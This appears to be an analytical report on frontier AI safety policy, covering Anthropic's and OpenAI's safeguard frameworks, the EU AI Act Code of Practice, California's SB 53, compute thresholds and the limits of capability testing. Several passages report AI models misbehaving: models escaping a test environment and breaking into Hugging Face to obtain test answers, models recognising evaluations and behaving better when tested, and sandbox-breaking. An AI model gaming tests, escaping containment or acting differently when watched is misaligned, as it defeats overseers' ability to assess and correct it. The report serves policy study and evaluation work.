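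The promise to delay applies only to a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the new threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument for safety or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for safety, it will delay until it matches their standard. Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances and says it would strongly consider doing so.

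These conditions reverse the missing-data rule in version 2.2, under which a lack of evidence about a model triggered the duty. Now the duty to delay does not apply when evidence about competitors is lacking, and Anthropic expects that "in many cases" it will not have enough information to tell whether the conditions hold.

The threshold for automated research has been hard to define, and Anthropic has rewritten it twice since February. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Doubling means two years of normal progress in one, so if models normally improve each year by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power, they would instead improve by the equivalent of an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Anthropic may act on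 an expected doubling as well as an observed one, but if it waits to observe the doubling, research will already be dangerously fast by the time it finds out.

### How far ambiguity explains the change

Anthropic's main stated reason was a collective action problem. If it paused while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. In the announcement, Anthropic named three pressures that together made the old policy unworkable:

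- the zone of ambiguity, which weakened the public case that the risks were serious;
- a political climate hostile to regulation;
- requirements at the higher safety levels that one company could hardly meet alone.

On the last of these, it cited the research organisation RAND's conclusion that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

Ambiguous test results mattered because Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, and a company is less persuasive when it can say only that it cannot rule out a danger. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected this situation to last a long time and thought a unilateral pause would look like a false alarm. But he also opposed committing Anthropic to pause alone, whatever the evidence showed. Better tests might therefore have strengthened the case for regulation without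 preserving the old promise.

The AI R&D-4 threshold is a clearer example of a duty that disappeared as measurement became difficult. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said in a note on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one. Under the old threshold, Anthropic would have had to write a case showing that it had reduced the risks from models pursuing the wrong goals to an acceptable level. The practical loss is small, because Anthropic was already publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models and still has to do so. But it can now meet its duty with a report that finds the risk too high, whereas the old duty required it to explain why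 the risk was acceptable.

The consequences of crossing a threshold also affected how Anthropic judged the evidence. Williams and Freund note that declaring that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to pause, which gave it a reason not to do so. Karnofsky has said that he felt this pressure, although he does not think it led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Treating the unknown as dangerous works best when the test is accurate and a regulator sees the result. A company that interprets its own ambiguous tests can escape the duty to mitigate by deciding that weak evidence of safety is good enough.

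Reducing the consequences of a positive finding should make the company's reports more honest, but it also removes much of the reason for having a threshold. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises others had relied on, including people who decided to work there or accepted its policy as a substitute for stricter regulation. He notes that the old exception applied when a competitor reached a dangerous level first, whereas Anthropic is now willing to get there first. He still thinks announcing the change early was better than abandoning the policy when it became burdensome.

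Williams and Freund reach a more favourable conclusion. They never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also think Anthropic could easily have made more unconditional commitments, such as setting minimum spending on its safety goals or requiring board approval to release very capable models.

In line with that suggestion, Anthropic could have kept the rule that an unresolved threshold counts as crossed, but attached lighter duties to it. An outside review, for example, is far less burdensome than a pause, so the company would have less reason to avoid it. Version 3.4 requires an outside review of some reports, but only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out important information. If Anthropic is unsure, the review is not compulsory,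 although the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can ask for one.

### Risk reports

Anthropic now has to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report must describe the main dangers, the evidence about the models, and the safeguards in use, and must explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must also cover some unreleased models that Anthropic uses internally. Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals, called a Frontier Safety Roadmap, but they are not binding.

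The first report, in February 2026, concluded that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR (2026), an outside reviewer of that part of the report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion and criticised the rigour of its argument. The review did not show that the risk was high, but it gave readers a reason to doubt Anthropic's judgement. Under the earlier versions, they would usually have had only that judgement to rely on.

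The second report came out in August. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its models had reached the top of the scale on its best tests. It also raised its rating, from very low to low, for the risk that misaligned models in high-stakes settings might pursue goals their developers did not intend.

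The report also revealed a failure in Anthropic's precautionary safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, so they were probably less dangerous than the general public. Still, Anthropic was treating its models as though they had crossed the threshold, and it took eleven months to notice that a large group of users was outside the main protection. The lapse shows that a rule about when safeguards apply is of limited use unless someone checks that they are running.

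The disclosure is some evidence that the reports work. Mowshowitz had doubted their value, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) he wrote that he had been wrong, because Anthropic had revealed alarming facts it did not have to disclose. Readers still depend on Anthropic to find and report such problems.

By then the uncertainty had also shifted to more capable models and more serious weapons. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, records that this later model had probably crossed the threshold for helping novices make known weapons. If so, ASL-3 was in place before the model that needed it. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 was still below the threshold for new kinds of weapons. In a review, MCNAIR objects that this judgement relied mostly on evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback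 on chemical weapons.

### OpenAI's High designations

OpenAI has also added safeguards without deciding that a model had crossed a threshold. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. In biology, High means a model could meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known biological or chemical threat.

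In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for its users. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its threshold for High capability in biology, but would treat the model as High as a precaution. OpenAI therefore added automated monitoring of conversations about biology and penalties for users who sought dangerous help.

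OpenAI did the same for cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. A model is High in this field if, for example, it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI again lacked definitive evidence that the model reached this level but could not rule it out. It added monitoring for suspicious requests and a programme that gives vetted security professionals fuller access. The programme matters because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers, so blocking everyone would prevent more useful work than it does for biological weapons.

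In each of these decisions, the company could add the safeguards and still release the model. The decisions show that Anthropic and OpenAI will sometimes treat an unmeasured risk as dangerous when the burden of doing so is moderate, but they provide little evidence of what either company would do if the only adequate safeguard were a long delay. OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, much as the second version of Anthropic's framework did.

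The companies differ more on cybersecurity. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed cyber operations as a subject for continuing assessment but set no threshold and required no safeguards, and version 3.0 dropped the category. Anthropic can still restrict a model that might help hackers, but its policy has no cyber threshold that an ambiguous test result could trigger.

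## The EU and California: legal duties for frontier AI

Anthropic and OpenAI can rewrite their safeguard policies, but two laws now impose duties they cannot cancel. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce those models' risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Under both laws, whether a model falls under these duties depends on how much computation was used to train it. A developer can calculate that amount even when nobody can measure what the model can do.

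### The AI Act's presumption

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for models with "systemic risk", which is roughly the risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must assess and mitigate the model's systemic risks unless it successfully contests this presumption.

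The provider therefore has the burden of proof, as employers did under OSHA's policy on carcinogens. But OSHA's presumption led directly to the lowest feasible limit, whereas the provider of a model above 10²⁵ operations must first assess it, and the safeguards depend on what the provider finds. If the presumption is mistaken, the provider may have to do no more than investigate. The European Commission, the EU's executive, may also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

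In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code that explains how to comply with the AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* deals with systemic risk. Providers may choose other methods, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes. A company that has not signed the code must still meet the Act's duties.

### What the Code requires when evidence is missing

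The chapter's opening principles include the precautionary principle, which signatories recognise as important where "the lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment". The chapter applies it only to risk identification, where providers should extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption. Extrapolation can lead providers to identify a danger before anyone has direct evidence of it, but it does not determine which safeguards the danger requires.

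The commitments that follow are more demanding. Every provider must analyse four risks, however unlikely it thinks they are:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

For each risk, the provider must estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate" instead of a number, so the lack of a precise figure does not justify leaving a risk out. The EPA gave that justification when it stopped assigning a dollar value to the health benefits of cleaner air.

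The provider must then decide what level of risk it will accept. Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, it defines risk tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current abilities. A provider may use other criteria if tiers do not suit a risk, but not for the four listed risks. It therefore needs measurable tiers for loss of control and for manipulation, although both are hard to test.

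Requiring measurable tiers makes it harder for a provider to redefine a tier after it sees the test results. It also encourages providers to base tiers on what is easy to measure. Anthropic's quick biology tests, for example, produced clear scores but left it unclear whether the model was dangerous. A provider could similarly test how often a model changes people's minds in a ten-minute chat, which may not reveal much about an influence campaign that lasts for months.

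The Code partly corrects for poor tests by requiring a safety margin. When setting this margin, the provider must consider how each part of its analysis could be wrong. The model may improve after the assessment, the testers may have failed to bring out its full abilities, or users may get around the safeguards. The provider should also consider how accurate similar assessments were in the past.

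Suppose a provider sets a tier at 80% on a series of expert tasks, its new model scores 72%, and better prompting raised the scores of earlier models by ten points after release. A ten-point margin puts the new model at 82%, above the tier, while a five-point margin leaves it at 77%, below it. Congress fixed the margin for missing pesticide data at a factor of ten, but the Code lets the provider choose its own margin and explain it to the regulator.

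A similar rule applies when outside evaluation is missing. Appendix 3.5 normally requires independent evaluators to test the model as well. If the provider searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still finds nobody qualified, it may continue without them. It must then account for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This prevents a shortage of evaluators from stopping every release, but a provider could treat the additional uncertainty as very small.

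By contrast, one exception lets a provider skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". To show this, the provider must find no materially different way the new model could cause harm, run quick benchmarks on which it scores no higher than the reference model, and know of no difference that would materially increase the risk. It must also allow a sufficiently wide margin for measurement errors.

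A model that was on the market before the Code was published can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, as long as the provider knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The Toxic Substances Control Act was similarly lenient towards chemicals already on the market. Older AI models have had many users, so their common problems have probably been found, but a year or two of use is much weaker evidence about a rare catastrophe.

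### Whether a provider may proceed without a clear result

Measure 4.2 allows a provider to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. A provider that has not assessed a risk has not made that determination, so on the plain wording it must wait. It must also act if it can foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable. It may have to add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model, and then assess the risks again.

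A provider can assess risk even when tests are inconclusive, because it does not need to know exactly what its model can do. Suppose tests cannot show whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. The provider can assume that it would, add filters that block dangerous answers, and hire people to try to get past them. If the filters stop enough of these attempts, the provider can reasonably call the remaining risk acceptable. Anthropic took much the same approach with Claude Opus 4.

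This works only if safeguards exist for the worst plausible case. If a provider cannot tell whether a model would evade its control, and has no safeguard it would trust if the model did, it cannot honestly determine that the risk is acceptable. Measure 4.2 then requires the provider to hold the model back. This duty is stronger than Anthropic's current promise to delay, which depends on what its competitors do.

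The Code's principle of proportionality is one of two features that weaken the duty in practice. Under this principle, the depth of an assessment should match the size of the risk. A provider needs some idea of the risk to apply it, and might argue that a danger without much evidence deserves only a light investigation. A light investigation is unlikely to produce more evidence, so the risk could be rated small indefinitely. The EPA faced the same problem under the 1976 chemicals law, when it needed evidence of risk to order the tests that would produce such evidence.

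The Code leaves less room for this argument than the chemicals law did. Providers must evaluate the four listed risks in any case, and they recognise that they will often need the most advanced methods unless a simpler one can "conclusively" rule a risk out. The proportionality principle refers particularly to the level of detail in documents and reports. A provider could use it to justify a shorter report on a weak model, but would struggle to justify skipping the tests on a strong one.

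The provider's power to set its own criteria matters more. The provider chooses the tiers, the safety margin and the amount of risk it will accept, so two companies with identical test results could reach opposite decisions and each comply with its own framework. Bank supervisors, by contrast, set the multiplier and the number of prices that a bank's model needs. AI regulators have much less experience, and any number they wrote into the Code might have been out of date within months. But a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to judge its risks acceptable.

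The main check is that the provider must send a report of its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must justify the decision, describe the safety margins and list the conditions under which the justification would fail. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model is released. The provider normally delivers it by the day of release, but can sometimes send the full version up to 15 business days later. In the United States, makers of new chemicals must wait for the EPA's decision, so an AI company can bring a product with an unresolved risk to market much faster than a chemical company can.

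### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

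The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One group of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another group went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

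If a company's answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself. Missing information can therefore lead to an investigation, but the AI Office needs staff to carry it out. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission chapter had supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff.

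The unit also depends on companies to report what has gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from "a corporate blog post", according to the Chinese-language report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

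Fines may not be the strongest sanction. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security, in *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thought an order to stop using a system until its owner could prove compliance might hurt more than a fine, since the company would bear the losses each day until it supplied the proof.

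### California's duty to publish and comply

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Most of the duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

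A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests for those capabilities, applies safeguards based on the results, and reviews the safeguards before releasing a model. When it releases a frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state separate summaries of the risks from using its models internally, by default every three months.

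The law covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with certain weapons, carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. "Foreseeable and material" is a vaguer test than the benzene plurality's "significant risk". A developer might still argue that a danger was not material if the developer's tests could not confirm it.

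SB 53 has no default rule for inconclusive tests, so two developers that cannot tell whether their models would help someone make a biological weapon can have different duties. If the first has promised in its framework to treat an unresolved threshold as crossed, it must add the safeguards that the framework attaches to that threshold. If the second has promised only to consider the test results when it decides whether to release, it can consider them, release the model without further safeguards and still comply.

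Neither company may misrepresent the result. If the second developer announced that tests had shown its model to be safe, it could face a penalty for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. An honest summary would show customers, researchers and legislators that the question was still open. This is better than secrecy, but SB 53 does not require anyone to act on the information.

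The first developer can also withdraw its promise. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. California therefore makes a company's own missing-data rule enforceable, but only while the rule remains in its framework. The law also gives developers a reason to promise little, because a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one.

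The penalty is small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that counts as large, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. If safeguards would cost $10 million, a company that cared only about the fine would break its promise once and pay the $1 million. Bad publicity and the risk of other lawsuits may be better deterrents.

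| | EU, under the Code of Practice | California |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Model below that level | The Commission may designate it | No duty |
| Tests are inconclusive | The provider adds a safety margin and may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable | The developer follows its own framework and publishes a summary of the results |
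| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation |

California may soon demand more of AI companies. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, describes proposals from Governor Gavin Newsom that would have independent evaluators continually oversee every major AI company and let the state order a model's shutdown in an emergency. The next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue them, but the legislature has not yet voted on any. California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI over the attacks on Hugging Face.

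### How well training compute tracks danger

Lawmakers chose training compute for practical reasons. Developers can estimate it before training begins, so they know early whether the law will apply. Calculating it does not require agreement on what counts as a dangerous ability, and a model's poor performance on a test does not lower the figure. Models trained with more compute have also generally been more capable.

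The last of these reasons has become weaker. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Many took considerably less. The figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so it is comparable with California's definition.

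Most of the year's Claude models therefore fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations is 20% below California's threshold but eight times the EU's. Kaplan did not publish a figure for each model, so some of the smaller ones may fall below the EU's threshold too.

Anthropic probably remains subject to SB 53 because of its largest models. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10²⁶. But SB 53 requires the framework and the release reports to cover only frontier models. A company could therefore meet every duty for its largest model and have none under SB 53 for a smaller one that is nearly as capable.

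A duty that depends on a proxy, such as the amount of computation used, can fail even when the developer measures the proxy perfectly. A developer may know exactly that its computation falls below SB 53's threshold but have no idea whether its model could help with a biological weapon, and SB 53 does not require it to find out. Missing-data rules do not help here, because the developer already has the figure that the threshold depends on.

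The EU's lower compute threshold and its power to designate models make this less likely. But the Commission needs evidence about a model to designate it, and a provider below 10²⁵ FLOP has no duty to produce the full risk assessment that would supply that evidence. Outsiders can test a publicly available model, so the problem is less severe than it was for untested chemicals. It is worse for models that a company uses only internally.

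A fixed compute threshold also becomes less protective as training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to produce this year, and better methods cut that to a third every year. Next year the same ability would take 10²⁶ operations, which does not exceed California's threshold. In three years it would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵, just above the EU's threshold, and in four years it would take fewer operations than the EU's threshold too.

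Cheaper hardware also lets more companies exceed the threshold with ordinary models. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and suggested that the Commission update the threshold or make the presumption easier to contest. They worried that the threshold would cover models that are no longer near the frontier. Raising it would reduce that problem but increase the risk of missing models at the frontier, which Kaplan's figures show can happen with a high threshold.

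Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, favours a lower training-compute threshold. Anthropic called 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. McCandlish said the higher threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. He also thought the change might cover more of Anthropic's models than its competitors', because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, although the EU already requires Anthropic to do much of this work.

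David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower threshold would burden smaller developers and help their richer competitors. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his view that the proposed line is about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ operations of leading models. Kaplan's figures, published four days after Sacks spoke, undercut that comparison because the gap is less than tenfold for most of the year's Claude models. The concern about cost is fairer, but California's revenue test already spares small companies from most duties at any level of compute.

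Suppose a lower threshold brought in another 100 models a year and each assessment cost $2 million, for a total of $200 million. The assessments would pay for themselves if they had at least a 2% chance each year of leading a developer to prevent an accident that would do $10 billion of harm. A duty to assess can justify a lower threshold than a duty to install expensive safeguards, because a false alarm costs less.

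The dispute also shows that outsiders have trouble checking the figure. AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, and McCandlish said people had generally overestimated Anthropic's. Nesov had estimated 3 × 10²⁶ operations for one series of Claude models, but after Kaplan's announcement thought several of them were probably below 10²⁶. A regulator with the power to demand records can check the figure more reliably, but it has to know which companies to ask.

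### Alternatives to compute

SB 53 addresses some of these problems. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model to keep up with the frontier. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law applies to them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. But it can only advise the legislature, so the existing threshold remains in force until lawmakers change it.

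One possible replacement is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies use it to set common limits on their progress. Kaplan replied that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures he used for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

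| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. California's measure of total training compute is better in this respect because it includes reinforcement learning. Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the loss figure once a limit depended on it. He prefers to combine measures such as capability scores taken after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the company.

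Capability scores are closer than compute to what the laws are meant to control. But if a duty to test applies only to models that score as dangerous, somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the duty applies, a problem that compute thresholds were supposed to avoid. Lawmakers could instead require tests above a low compute threshold and base the choice of safeguards on the results. The EU has roughly this arrangement. California has a higher threshold and lets each developer decide what an unclear result means.

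## AI duties when testing stops working

Basing safeguards on test results works only if the tests separate dangerous models from safe ones. In 2026 many tests became worse at this, because some were now too easy for the best models and models could increasingly detect when they were being tested.

### Tests that models have outgrown

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that a stronger model can hardly do better. If one model solves 99% of tasks of a certain kind and a stronger one solves 99.9%, their scores on a test of 100 such tasks will differ by about one point. On 100 harder tasks, where they solve 40% and 70%, the difference will be about 30 points. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, build a formal model in which a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best models. A fixed test therefore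 becomes less informative as models improve. They also assume that replacement questions become more and more expensive, because few experts can write a question that the best models fail.

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, rates models by the length of the programming tasks they can complete, measured by how long they take a human. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had few tasks left that could show where its ability ended. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had the same problem with cybersecurity, where its longest task, which takes an expert 12 hours, is too short to show where the best models become unreliable. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that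 AISI caps the amount of text a model may process, and that without the cap success rates are too high to calculate a limit.

Anthropic's biology tests have a similar problem. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, both above the 0.80 that the company considers notable. On virology questions with images, the model scored 0.58 and human experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model could significantly help novices make known weapons, so it treated that threshold as crossed, as it had for earlier models. It is also retiring a DNA-design test because it doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work biologically.

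On a test of running influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the campaigns targeted simulated people.

When a model saturates a test, it has done the tasks, but it remains unclear how much more it can do and whether the tasks resemble real harm. Other faults in testing are worse because, unlike saturation, they make a model look safer than it is.

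### A minimum but not a maximum

A model that completes a task has shown it can do it, but one that fails may only have needed better instructions or tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that tests can establish the least a model can do but never the most. It cites a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly.

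They allow an exception, in principle, for misuse by people, because testers need to find only more of a model's abilities than an attacker could, not all of them. Testers have some advantages, such as access to versions without safety training, but these disappear if someone steals or publishes the model's weights. The exception does not cover a model that acts on its own, since it might use abilities that no tester discovered.

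Barnett and Thiergart are right that a model's failure at a task doesn't prove the task is beyond its abilities, but regulators rarely need proof. A failure after months of skilled effort is better evidence of a model's limits than a failure after an afternoon. The gap between first and best results may also shrink because newer models depend less on supporting software, although Barnett and Thiergart consider this very uncertain.

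### Dangers with few tests

Testers can also miss a danger because nobody wrote a test for it. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 questions from public benchmarks with the EU's list of model capabilities. Of the questions relevant to regulation, 61.6% concerned a model's tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned reliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Developers have private tests for some of these capabilities, but outsiders cannot check for them using the public benchmarks in the analysis.

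Existing tests can also be faulty. A study cited by Caban found flawed tasks in 7 of 10 popular benchmarks for AI agents, including airline-booking tasks, 38% of which an agent passed by doing nothing. Caban argues that such errors multiply. If task design preserves 70% of the useful signal, simulating users with software preserves 80% of the remainder, and grading preserves 75% of that, the evaluation retains 42% (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). The percentages are illustrative, and Caban presents the multiplication only as a rule of thumb.

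### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed this awareness about 13% of the time in one set of tests, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. The model generally behaved unusually well after noticing a test. Anthropic could not rule out that this partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

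Models have become more aware of being tested since then. The website remio reports that in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, Claude Mythos Preview showed internal signs of recognising a test without mentioning it. That figure comes from the model's internal activity, so it can't be compared directly with the 13%. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models, and that its internal activity appeared to differ largely according to whether it was in a test or in real use. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were saying they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this made their real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

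None of this shows that the models behave badly outside tests. When researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, it behaved worse in some cases, but still at least as well as its predecessors. Anthropic saw only modest effects on Sonnet 5's behaviour. But a well-behaved model and one that behaves well only in tests can produce the same test results.

### What a passed test is worth

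Bayes' rule shows how much passing a test should change the probability that a model is dangerous. Let p be the probability, before the test, that a model is dangerous, and m the probability that the test misses a dangerous model. If the test never flags a safe model, a model that passes has probability pm / (pm + 1 − p) of being dangerous.

If 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous (p = 0.2), a test that passes every safe model but misses 10% of the dangerous ones will pass 800 safe models and 20 dangerous ones. About 2.4% of the passing models are then dangerous. If the test misses 90% of the dangerous models, it passes 180 of them, and about 18% of the 980 passing models are dangerous. That is close to the original 20%, so a developer that relies on this second test learns little from a pass.

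Whether that matters depends on the cost of safeguards. Suppose they cost $10 million and would prevent all of a $200 million harm, so the break-even probability is 5%. Without a test, the developer should install them, because 20% is well above 5%. This is what it can expect to pay, in safeguards and harm together, if it leaves them out after a pass:

| Test | Safeguards on flagged models | Expected harm from missed models | Total |
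|---|---|---|---|
| No test, safeguards installed | $10 million | 0 | $10 million |
| Misses 10% | $1.8 million | $4 million | $5.8 million |
| Misses 90% | $0.2 million | $36 million | $36.2 million |

The better test is worth up to $4.2 million, which is what it saves compared with installing safeguards on every model. The worse test is worth nothing to a developer that understands it, since the safeguards are justified whether or not the model passes. A developer that trusts the worse test loses $26.2 million compared with not testing. With these costs, a pass justifies leaving out the safeguards only if the test misses fewer than about 21% of dangerous models.

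More tests help only if they fail for different reasons. If a model passes ten tests that each miss 90% of dangerous models, and the tests' errors are independent, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 20% to about 8%. If every test misses the same models, for example because those models recognise all ten as tests, the chance falls only to about 18%, the same as after one test.

A saturated test can also fail by flagging nearly every model. If 20% of models are dangerous, and a test flags all of them along with 90% of the safe ones, a flagged model still has only about a 22% chance of being dangerous.

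The miss rate is the hardest of these numbers to find. To measure it directly, testers would need a collection of models they already knew to be dangerous. The GPT-4 Turbo result suggests that the miss rate can be very high when testers have not tried hard, but one example is not enough to estimate the rate for the tests developers use now.

### One model under five duties

Consider a company that has trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The model passes every test for dangerous abilities but often remarks that it seems to be in a test. The staff no longer trust the results and put the chance of danger at 18%. What the company must do next depends on the form of its duty:

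| What the duty depends on | The company must | It is tempted to | The likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A positive finding | Do nothing more | Avoid better tests | A dangerous model has no safeguards |
| Ruling out danger | Install the safeguards | Accept weak evidence of safety | A safe model has safeguards it does not need |
| Training compute | Do whatever the law requires above the threshold | Train just below the threshold | Either, because compute tracks danger only roughly |
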